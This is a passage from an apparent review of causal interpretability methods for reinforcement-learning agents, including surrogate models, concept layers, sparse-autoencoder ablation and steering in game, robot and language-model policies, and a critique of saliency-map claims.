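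The formula also makes an intervention harder to carry out. A DQN can score every action from an edited frame alone, but the advantage for the A3C agents also depends on a next state and a reward. Only the game can supply these, and it cannot continue from a decoded picture.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate reproduces the agent's outputs on recorded states. *Faithfulness* is how closely the effects it predicts match the effects measured by changing the agent's feature. If T is the surrogate's prediction, A is the agent's output, and ΔT and ΔA are the changes in each when someone sets a feature to a new value, the two errors are

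fidelity error = mean over recorded states of (T − A)²

faithfulness error = mean over the same states of (ΔT − ΔA)².

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still predict effects badly, or the reverse. Take the invented Pong agent that scores "up" as 2e, where e is the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that the ball's height b has a correlation of 0.99 with e. The surrogate 1.98b accounts for 98% of the variance in the agent's scores, so its fidelity is high, but it predicts that raising the ball by one unit raises the score by 1.98, when the true effect is zero. The surrogate 2e + 5 is off by 5 on every score but predicts every effect correctly.

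Another difficulty with trees is that their predictions change in steps. Suppose an agent's advantage for "down" rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 as the distance to the upper pillar shrinks from 40 pixels to 0. A tree with one split at 20 pixels would predict 0.1 for the far half and 0.3 for the near half.

| Change in distance | Agent's change | Tree's change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 18 pixels | 0.04 | 0.2 |
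| 18 to 2 pixels | 0.16 | 0 |

More splits reduce these errors but make the tree harder to read. Some of the trees that Liu and colleagues used for comparison have a linear regression in each leaf, which can fit a steady slope. Those regressions have trouble separating the effects of features that vary together.

RAMi's experiments measure fidelity and size but don't compare the tree's predicted effects with the agent's measured effects, so they provide no direct evidence of faithfulness. RAMi has all the components for such a test. A researcher could change Z₃,₁ in a few thousand latent lists, pass the old and new lists through the complete tree, and decode the same lists for the agent. Plotting the tree's changes against the agent's would show how far to trust the tree's rules.

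One could also set each latent feature at random, independently of the others, and fit the tree to the action values the agent assigns to the decoded frames. The features then no longer vary together, so differences between leaves estimate average effects, provided that the decoder changes only the intended features and the frames remain realistic enough for the agent's response to be meaningful.

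### Causal graphs fitted to recorded play

Other surrogates describe how the game develops while the agent plays, rather than how the agent scores its actions. An early example is the *action influence model*, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) introduced. This is a causal graph of the game's variables in which each arrow belongs to an action. As *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) defines it, the model has a separate equation for every pair of action a and variable v:

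v = f(a, v)( the causes of v under action a ).

The original example was a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with 4 actions and 9 variables, which would give up to 36 equations. To explain why the agent did not choose another action, the method uses the equations to simulate that action and compares its outcome with that of the chosen action.

The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the equations only approximate the true ones because those are hard to find. It also reports a study in which people who saw these explanations became better at predicting the agent's behaviour and more satisfied with the explanations, but did not trust the agent significantly more.

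*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the arrows as causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. This is a strong reading, because an equation for how an army grows when the agent trains soldiers describes the game, and an agent can play well without containing anything like that equation.

Zhang and colleagues designed the CausalXRL framework to remove two practical limits of these models. The original models require experts to draw the graph beforehand. A later version finds the graph with statistical independence tests, which become very slow as the number of variables grows. Zhang and colleagues also argue that tying arrows to actions produces trivial explanations in strategy games. For instance, attacking units can only attack, so a viewer learns nothing new from an arrow between them and the enemy's base.

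CausalXRL fits a model to replays, then varies one feature in the model while holding the others fixed. Experts choose the features, and the researchers record them whenever one changes and standardize the numerical ones. For each pair of features i and j, they fit Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a sum of many regression trees that also gives a range of uncertainty. They then compare the predicted change in i with j set to 1 and with j set to 0, and draw an arrow from j to i if the middle 95% of the estimated differences lies entirely above or below zero.

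This produces a *global graph* of the whole set of games. A *local model* applies the same fitted trees to a single moment and labels each arrow with its estimated strength.

**The assumption.** These differences are causal effects only under *conditional ignorability*, the formal version of Zhang and colleagues' assumption that their features include every confounder. If Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes that would follow from setting j to 1 and to 0, and X is the set of remaining features, the assumption is that

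Y(1) and Y(0) are independent of j, given X.

In other words, among moments with the same X, the value of j must be as good as random.

That is hard to accept for counts of units. The full state of a 16-by-16 MicroRTS map has 27 features per cell, including each unit's health and current action, and shows where every unit is. If enemy units stand next to the agent's base, the agent may build more defenders and also lose workers. In the counts, defenders would then appear to reduce the number of workers. Zhang and colleagues had to add elapsed time as a feature, since the model might otherwise connect events only because they happen at the same stage of a game.

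The fitted trees also leave out the current value of the outcome feature, the number of enemy heavy units. The agent may build particular units because it sees enemy heavy units, and their number can fall only if some exist. The current number could therefore influence both the agent's army and the next change in the enemy's.

Whether some arrows appear also depends on what share of the range must lie on one side of zero. Raising the required share from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from the example graph, and raising it to 99% removed three more. Those three included both arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, which Zhang and colleagues interpret elsewhere as a trade-off in what the agent builds.

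To test the local models, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 games in each of four environments and predicted the agent's actions. Each prediction is a weighted average over the features shown in the graph as causes of the action. They used only moments for which the graph included such causes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
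|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but in the terms used here it measures fidelity, because it compares predicted and actual actions on recorded states. The predictions may have improved because of BART's flexibility rather than the causal graph. BART sums many trees, which makes it more flexible than a single tree or a linear model, and the comparison doesn't include a BART model that uses all the features without a graph.

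Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct when the players could see a local model, compared with four of eight when they instead had Shapley values and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues present this as exploratory evidence because there were few participants.

They describe the graphs as surrogates of the policy's behaviour that are not intended "to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". An arrow from the agent's barracks to its ranged units may therefore help a viewer follow the game, but it doesn't show how an extra barracks would change any action value.

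### Perturbing the agent while it plays

A researcher who can run the agent doesn't have to rely on recordings and an ignorability assumption. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, intervene on the actions during play. At every step t, they add a small random shift to the action the agent has chosen:

executed action = Aₜ + δAₜ, where δAₜ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.

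The shifts come from a random number generator, so nothing in the game can influence both a shift and the reward. Kekić and colleagues chose shifts just large enough to start harming the agent's performance. Larger shifts would provide more information about the effect of the actions but would also move the agent further from its normal behaviour.

A game of several hundred steps contains far too many states, actions and shifts to interpret one by one. Kekić and colleagues therefore summarise them in a model with a single cause Z and a single outcome Y, the total reward:

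Z = τ(states, actions), Y = αZ + noise.

A second function, ω, converts a series of shifts into one shift of Z. They fit τ and ω to achieve *interventional consistency*, which means that applying the shifts in the game and then calculating Z and Y should give nearly the same distribution as shifting Z directly by ω in the small model. To keep the result readable, they build τ and ω as sums of separate contributions from each variable at each time, which they can show as heat maps.

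They prove that a perfectly consistent summary exists only for a restricted family of systems, and that if one exists, it is unique apart from the scale and zero point of Z. The uniqueness proof assumes that noise enters the game additively and that the shifts can take any value. They conjecture that if the shifts cover only a limited range, infinitely many summaries could satisfy their main measure of consistency. To reduce this risk, they add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a Gaussian.

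Kekić and colleagues first tested the method on ten artificial systems for which they knew the correct summary, and it recovered τ and ω closely. Neither RAMi nor CausalXRL has been tested against known effects in a comparable way.

They then applied it to two agents that swing a pendulum upright. The first agent earned more reward when it swung the pendulum clockwise than when it swung it anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For the second, the fitted ω showed that more negative torque (turning force) late in the episode would increase the reward. This was because the agent let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then pushed it through a full turn to bring it upright again, as the recorded motion showed.

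For a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis, the summary linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early, and to balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket were consistent with this.

The result for torque comes from an intervention, because the actions received random shifts. The results for the ball's path have weaker causal support. They show which balls are difficult for the robot in the simulation, but no one changed a ball's path while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

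Kekić and colleagues also measure a different outcome from the one RAMi is meant to explain: the reward the agent earns, which is useful for finding out why it fails. Total reward does not show whether the second pendulum agent overestimated the value of its late torque or estimated it correctly and still chose badly. The experiments use continuous actions and a few measured variables. They expect that the approach could be adapted to discrete actions, such as "up" and "down", and that image inputs would first need a suitable representation.

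### A comparison with random attribution

A weak comparison can make a causal explanation look better supported than it is. In a survey with its own experiments, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called ExplainableSCM. It trains a network f to predict the next state from the current state and action, and defines the importance of a feature as

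mean of | ∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ |,

the average sensitivity of the predicted next state to that feature. They tested it on CartPole and LunarLander and measured how much the importance scores varied between similar states. The variance was 96% lower than for random attribution in CartPole and 68% lower in LunarLander, an average of 82%.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, but random attribution was the only alternative they tested. A correlation calculated from the same recordings might have been just as stable. Stability is also easy to achieve without accuracy, since a method that always gave every feature the same score would have a variance of zero.

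The formula contains the model of the game but not the agent's policy or values. If two agents visited the same states and took the same actions, they would receive identical importance scores, even if one relied on the pole's angle and the other on a different feature that varied with it. The network's predictions of the next state had an average correlation of 0.997 with the true values, which is good evidence that it had learned the physics of the two tasks. The survey recommends checking causal models on interventions held out from training. Applying this to an explanation of an agent would require changing the pole's angle in the agent's input and measuring how its outputs respond.

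## Changing a feature inside the agent

Editing a frame can change more than the intended feature, and a surrogate model only approximates the agent. A researcher can avoid both problems by changing the feature inside the agent's own network while it runs. This requires knowing where the network represents the feature. Designers choose that location when they build an agent with a concept layer, but someone has to find it in an ordinary trained network.

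### Setting a concept in a concept layer

An agent with a concept layer consists of a network g, which turns the state s into a list of concepts, and a network f, which receives only that list:

decision = f(g(s)).

To intervene on a concept, a researcher overwrites its entry in the list and runs f again. The other entries stay exactly as they were. If f outputs action values, the effect on action a of setting concept j to v is

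f(c with cⱼ = v)ₐ − f(c)ₐ,

where c is the original list. This needs no decoder and no reconstructed baseline.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, built agents of this kind for five games with image input. They mainly aimed to train g with few human labels. *LICORICE* needed 300 to 5,000 labelled states per game, whereas an earlier method used 1 to 15 million. They also tested what happens when someone corrects the concepts during play.

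For this test, Ye and colleagues made the concepts unreliable by giving each discrete concept a 20% chance of changing at random, which greatly reduced the reward. DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, has 12 concepts. If the errors are independent, all 12 are right in only 0.8¹², or 7%, of the steps. The researchers then set concepts back to their true values one after another, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on its own. The reward rose as they corrected more concepts.

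Giving every discrete concept the same error rate makes the gains easier to compare. With the real predictor, a concept could have a large effect on the agent's choice and still bring no gain, because the predictor already predicts it correctly.

Ye and colleagues also show two DoorKey frames in which correcting one concept, whether the door is open, changed the agent's action. Their experiments measure reward and chosen actions. The agents have no action values because they learned with PPO, which trains a policy directly.

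### Overriding and ablating groups of Go positions

In Pravetz's Go agent, the list of concepts has only one entry, the number of the group to which the agent assigns the position. Of the 2,500 overrides described earlier (five for each of 500 positions), 69.4% changed the move. The rate varied widely between positions, with a median of 80%. Pravetz suggests that some positions leave so few moves that the group hardly matters.

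An override in this agent replaces nearly all of the policy's information about the board, whereas changing one concept in DoorKey leaves eleven others in place. The 69.4% therefore measures how often two groups lead to different moves, not how much any particular fact about the board matters.

The rate also depends on which groups the override inserts. Another of Pravetz's agents, trained to imitate the Go program GnuGo, put every position it met during play into the same group and still won 98% of its games. Overriding that group with one that never occurred in play could change the agent's move.

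The reported p-value, 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶, matches a one-sided test against a change rate of 50%. But for a policy that always takes its top-scoring move, the rate would be 0% if the group had no influence. The p-value is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, and the change rate is more useful.

The ablation experiment described earlier replaced the agent's move with a random legal one whenever a position fell into the chosen group. It did not change the groups themselves. The table shows the results for the four groups with the largest drops, with 500 games for each group. Without ablation, the agent won every game.

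| Group | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves | Points lost | Points lost per 1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 | 3.1 |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 | 1.6 |

With 500 games, the standard error of each win rate is about 1 to 2 percentage points, so the gap between C16 and the rest is far too large to be due to chance. Even with C16 ablated, the agent did much better than a player that makes every move at random, which won 3.5% of its games.

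These figures measure how much it matters to choose well in a group of positions, compared with choosing at random. The losses would probably have been smaller if the agent had played the move it prefers in the most similar group. A random move can also lead to positions the agent would never have reached, so a group's share of positions during the test may not match its share in normal play. Pravetz also reports that ablating three groups improved the win rate. That is impossible from a baseline of 100%, so those figures must use a different baseline.

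The effect of C16 is also specific to one clustering. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with other random seeds, the groups agreed only weakly. The adjusted Rand index was 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

### A concept layer that feeds action values

Most concept layers feed a policy, but the one in *Escaping Local Views* feeds action values. Its concepts have no human labels. Each agent in a team computes

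Q = w · Σ (αₖ + βₖ)cₖ + b,

where cₖ is a vector that represents concept k, and w and b are learned. The weight αₖ reflects how relevant the concept is to the team's situation, and βₖ reflects how it combines with the concepts of teammates.

The network calculates the weights from the concepts, and the α's always add up to 1, as do the β's. Changing one concept therefore also changes the weights of the others, so a concept's weights alone don't show its importance.

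In an invented example that leaves out the β's, two concepts would contribute 1.0 and 0.6 to Q("attack") at full weight. Each has a weight of 0.5, so Q is 0.8. Setting the first concept to a value that contributes nothing would lower Q by 0.5, to 0.3, if the weights stayed the same. If the change also shifts the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, Q is 0.48, so the actual effect is a fall of 0.32.

The study doesn't report effects of this kind on Q. The experiment described earlier, which switched off one concept at a time, measured win rates. To name the concepts, the study decodes each agent's observation from them and calculates how strongly each decoded quantity, such as an enemy's health, responds to a small change in a concept. This gives a reasonable idea of what a concept encodes, but a concept that encodes an enemy's health may still have little effect on the value of attacking.

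### What a concept carries besides its name

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Suppose a Flappy Bird agent has a concept called "pillar near" that ranges from 0 to 1. When a pillar is near, the predictor outputs 0.9 if the bird is rising and 0.7 if it is falling. The policy can then learn to go up only when the value is below 0.8. If a researcher sets the concept to 1, its correct value, in a frame where the bird is falling, the action changes from "up" to "down". This happens because the edit removed the information that the bird was falling, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent goes down because a pillar is near.

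The vectors in *Escaping Local Views* leave even more room for this. The method calculates each one as

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻,

where p is the probability that the concept is present. The agent computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from everything it has observed so far. Setting p to 0 leaves c⁻, which still varies with the agent's history, so "absent" isn't one fixed value.

The training procedure affects the risk. The usual approach trains g and f together on the sum of a reward loss and a concept loss, so the reward can shape g to encode useful extra information in the exact concept values. Ye and colleagues instead fit g to the labels alone and freeze it while f learns from reward. The reward then cannot shape g, although f can still exploit any extra information that g's outputs contain.

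For yes-or-no concepts, a simple test is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. If the agent plays just as well, it doesn't need the information in the exact values. Rounding may not remove all the extra information, because the predictor's errors can also carry some. For example, if the predictor misses a nearby pillar mainly when the bird is falling, a 0 is still evidence about the bird's speed.

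A concept layer can also leave out information the agent needs. In Breakout, Pravetz's agents with this layer played at random level. The groups didn't record the ball's velocity, so frames that required opposite moves ended up in the same group. Interventions on these groups would have been exact but would not have shown how the original agents tracked the ball.

### Ablation, steering and patching

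In an ordinary network, a feature is usually a direction d in the activations x of some layer. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies the direction, along with the feature's current strength z. The common edits all have the form

x′ = x + (z_new − z) · d,

after which the later layers run as usual. They differ only in the new strength.

| Edit | New strength | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|
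| Ablation | 0 | x − z · d |
| Scaling | αz | x + (α − 1)z · d |
| Steering | z + α | x + α · d |
| Clamping | a fixed value v | x + (v − z) · d |
| Patching | z*, the strength in another frame | x + (z* − z) · d |

Clamping corresponds most closely to do(Z = v). Patching has the advantage of using a feature strength that the network itself has produced. Researchers also patch whole layers by replacing x with the activations x* from another frame. This transfers every difference between the two frames at that layer, so it isolates a feature only if the frames differ in nothing else.

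For a DQN, a researcher would run the network on the same frame with and without the edit and take the difference in action values. Suppose the edit is in the last hidden layer, where the action values are a linear function of the activations, and adding one unit of d raises Q("up") by 0.3 and Q("down") by 0.1. The feature's strength is 2 in the current frame and 5 in another.

| Edit | Change in Q("up") | Change in Q("down") | Change in the preference for "up" |
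|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Steering with α = 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Patching from the other frame | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

All three rows describe the same feature in the same agent. If its strength were 0 in the current frame, ablation would change nothing, but steering would still add 0.3 and 0.1. Ablation measures how much the feature contributes to the current scores, while steering measures how sensitive the scores are to it. In earlier layers, the change in the scores is generally not proportional to the edit, so it helps to measure it at several strengths.

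A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations imperfectly, as a decoder does frames. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, measured how much this can reduce a network's success rate. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In OpenVLA, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any features. At layer 31, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%, even though the SAE accounted for 99.5% of the variance in the activations. At three earlier layers, it fell to almost zero.

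The same replacement hardly affected π0.5, which succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer Jin and colleagues tested. They attribute the difference to how the networks produce movements. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, while OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 possible values. A small error can change which value OpenVLA chooses, and such errors build up as the robot moves.

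To avoid the problem, they add only the change in the reconstruction:

x′ = x + decoder(z′) − decoder(z),

where z is now the SAE's whole list of strengths and z′ is the edited list. Whatever the SAE missed stays in x. This serves the same purpose as comparing an edited frame with a reconstructed one.

### Finding and editing features in game-playing agents

Researchers edited features in trained game agents before SAEs became common. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and buzzsaws. They split the network's activations into visual features and used attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the agent's value estimate V. They then edited the weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard at a time, and the agent failed more often because of that hazard. Because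 this test measured failures rather than changes in V, it supports the choice of features more than the estimated size of their effects on V.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They identified eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's location. They edited these channels by hand or patched in activations from another run, measured the mouse's behaviour, and found that they could partly control where it went. The network also represented the cheese's location redundantly, which may be one reason their control was only partial.

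A close match between a feature and a concept is much weaker evidence that the agent uses the feature than a successful edit is. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule. The study selected the SAE features that were right about a bucket at least 80% of the time, and at least one of them was active in every decision that used that bucket. However, this SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which encourages features that vary with the chosen bucket, whether or not the agent's later layers use them. The study didn't change any features to test whether they do.

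### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined both steps. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. Its network had three layers, each of which stored 32 numbers for every square and updated those numbers three times before each move.

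Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent stores a plan in the form of two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. To look for them, the researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games. A probe takes the 32 numbers g that a layer stores for a square and calculates a score for each value k,

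lₖ = wₖ · g,

where wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. It then picks the value with the highest score. With only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, such a probe can't do much planning of its own.

In 1,000 further games, the probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given only the board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input made little difference, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

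When the researchers drew the predicted directions on the board, the directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some paths had gaps. The paths also changed as the network ran. In one example, the agent first formed a short route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can predict a concept well even if the agent doesn't use that information. Both concepts describe the agent's later moves, so any part of the network that varies with those moves could help a probe predict the concepts.

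A probe also supplies a direction for an edit. Adding αwₖ to g changes the score of value k to

wₖ · (g + αwₖ) = lₖ + α‖wₖ‖².

A large enough α will therefore usually make the probe predict the new direction, whatever the agent does, so only the agent's behaviour can show whether the edit has changed its plan. Bush and colleagues intervened on the stored plans and were able to steer the agent into forming and carrying out different ones. This is good evidence that the agent uses these representations.

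They measured the agent's behaviour, not its action values, so the results don't show whether an edit reversed a strong preference or a slight one. Recording the agent's action scores before and after the edit would distinguish the two.

### Robot policies in closed loop

Robot policies such as OpenVLA and π0.5 output movements instead of action values, so researchers test the policies' features by letting the robot act. In a *closed-loop* test, each movement changes what the robot sees next, so small effects can accumulate. If editing a feature causes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, a task with 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A large fall in the success rate doesn't imply a large effect on any single decision.

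An SAE can have thousands of features, and closed-loop tests are slow, so Jin and colleagues first had to choose which ones to test. They located key moments in the path of the robot's hand and grouped similar ones, such as grasps or releases. They then selected the features whose activation changed most distinctly at these moments. For comparison, they selected the features with the highest average activation over the whole task, and a random set of the remaining live features, meaning those that were active at least once in the recorded runs.

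They set one feature at a time to zero while the robot worked on simulated tasks. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points. The ranges cover four layers.

| Part of the network | Features tied to key moments | Most active features | Random live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision and language part | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
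| π0.5, movement part | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, zeroing randomly chosen features doesn't disrupt the robot. But this comparison doesn't control for the size of the edit, because zeroing a feature removes z · d from the activations, which is larger when the feature is more active. The most active features are a better control for this. Zeroing them caused a loss of only 4.5 points, so strong activation alone doesn't explain the loss of 19.2.

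In the movement part of π0.5, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail. This shows that the robot needs these features, but doesn't link them to particular events. Jin and colleagues also found, in both π0.5 and OpenVLA, that zeroing features selected for one task harmed other tasks nearly as much as the chosen task. The features may belong to movement skills that many tasks share.

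Success rates can also miss effects entirely. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues scaled features in the movement part of π0.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Multiplying one feature from the random set by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 cm, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. In a different task, scaling a feature from the rankings raised the lift by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. These were the two clearest cases among the twelve features they plotted, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

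They also tried scaling on a real robot arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the last layer they tested left the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction. The results for earlier layers were noisier. For safety, they kept these edits within a narrow range.

### Does the robot move the way the name says?

A fall in success shows that a feature matters but not that its name is right. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* tests names more directly. It gives a feature a name such as "arm going down next" only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and it checks this on runs not used to choose the name. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features, so these features are fairly stable.

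The study then clamped one feature at a time to a fixed multiple of its highest recorded strength and counted how often the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, the share of steps in that direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping other features to the same multiple, or pushing the activations in random directions, hardly moved the arm. Because these edits are strong, they show that a feature can drive the arm but not how much it contributes at its ordinary strength.

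The results for π0.5 are more surprising. Clamping the feature named for movement in the +x direction *reduced* the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. The name correctly describes when the feature is active, but the feature's effect has the opposite sign.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network computes a movement m from an internal signal u and a feature z as

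m = 3u − z,

and z normally equals u. Then m = 2u in ordinary runs, so the movement and the feature always rise together. Raising z by 1 while u stays the same nevertheless lowers m by 1. The study found something compatible with this in π0.5. The gradient of the movement, an estimate of how it responds to small edits, pointed against every direction that predicted the movement, including those from linear probes.

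An associational attribution would have given this feature the wrong sign, so anyone who relied on it to steer the arm would have moved the arm opposite to the direction they intended.

### Action values and prediction errors in language models

Language models can learn simple reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, investigated whether a model does this with quantities like those in a DQN. One is the action value. The other is the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between a DQN's training target and its current estimate:

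δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

If Q(s, a) is 0.5, the reward r is 0.1, the highest action value in the next state s′ is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.14. The step went slightly better than expected, so a learner would raise Q(s, a).

Demircan and colleagues gave three such tasks to Llama 3 70B and trained SAEs on its activations. Some features closely tracked the temporal-difference errors and action values of a standard learning algorithm. Interventions on these features indicated that the model uses them to compute both quantities. This comes closer to action values than the other work on found features. But the action values are those of the standard algorithm, because the model outputs next-token probabilities and has no Q that a researcher could read directly.

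*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined a different case, a small language model whose weights change through reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Most of the change was in about ten features. Those that became stronger marked elements such as arithmetic operators, new steps and the edges of formulas.

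To find out what these features do, Du and colleagues added their directions to the activations of the original model:

x′ = x + α · Σ d_f,

where the sum runs over the strengthened features. They tried several values of α, and 10 worked best.

| Share of answers | Original model | Steered, α = 10 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
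| In the required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Random directions didn't produce the same peak. Most of the gain in the first row came from the model presenting answers in a form that the grading program could recognise, rather than from better maths. When Du and colleagues ignored the format and checked only whether the model reached the right answer, steering made a modest difference.

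They also ablated features in the trained model by subtracting each one's contribution wherever it was active. Removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially lowered accuracy, while removing comparable sets of formatting or random features had a negligible effect. Steering the formatting features was enough to reproduce most of the early improvement in the graded score, but the model needed the arithmetic features to solve the problems.

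## Do associational scores predict what interventions do?

One feature in the robot policy π0.5 rose and fell with a movement, but strengthening it pushed the arm in the opposite direction. A single case doesn't show how often associational evidence misleads. Measuring that requires comparing many claims or scores from recordings with the results of the matching interventions and counting how often they agree.

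### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Researchers compute a saliency map by altering pixels or taking a gradient, so it isn't a plain correlation. The associational step comes afterwards, when someone watches the map alongside the game and infers that the agent has learned something about an object. To see how often researchers had checked such inferences, Atrey and colleagues started with 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to explain agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, only 3 of which had any further experimental support.

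For one of those three, the researchers only produced more maps from more games. For the other two they changed the picture, for example by placing an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its usual moves, which supported the claim that it had memorised them. The 43 claims without such support include Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had memorised a routine, and Wang and colleagues' account of what the two streams of their Enduro network respond to. Some claims would be hard to test as worded, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

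Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own, formed by watching saliency maps of trained agents. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game's state. The game itself draws the altered frame, so the intervention needs no decoder and produces no reconstruction error.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, which is then highlighted on the saliency map. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be highlighted wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel's saliency weakened when it moved left and grew when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency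 pattern did not return.

This is evidence that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels in general. However, the experiment recorded only saliency, so it doesn't show whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel.

**The score in Amidar.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to tell how far along a memorised route it is. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways:

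- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned less reward under these four changes, by differing amounts, so it does depend on the score, which a good player could ignore. The saliency map was therefore right to highlight the score as worth testing. But it could not show how the agent used the score, because saliency followed nearly the same course under all four changes. For object saliency, which measures how the output changes when a whole object is masked, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, which accounts for at most 7.5% of the variance.

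Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in their table only the correlation of 0.041 is insignificant. The p-values are unreliable anyway, because they seem to treat 1,000 successive steps of play as independent observations. Atrey and colleagues also froze the reward and set the saliency to zero whenever the agent died early, which could produce some correlation by itself.

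In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. In 1,000 recorded frames, object saliency had no consistent relation to distance, with correlations ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. They conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency.

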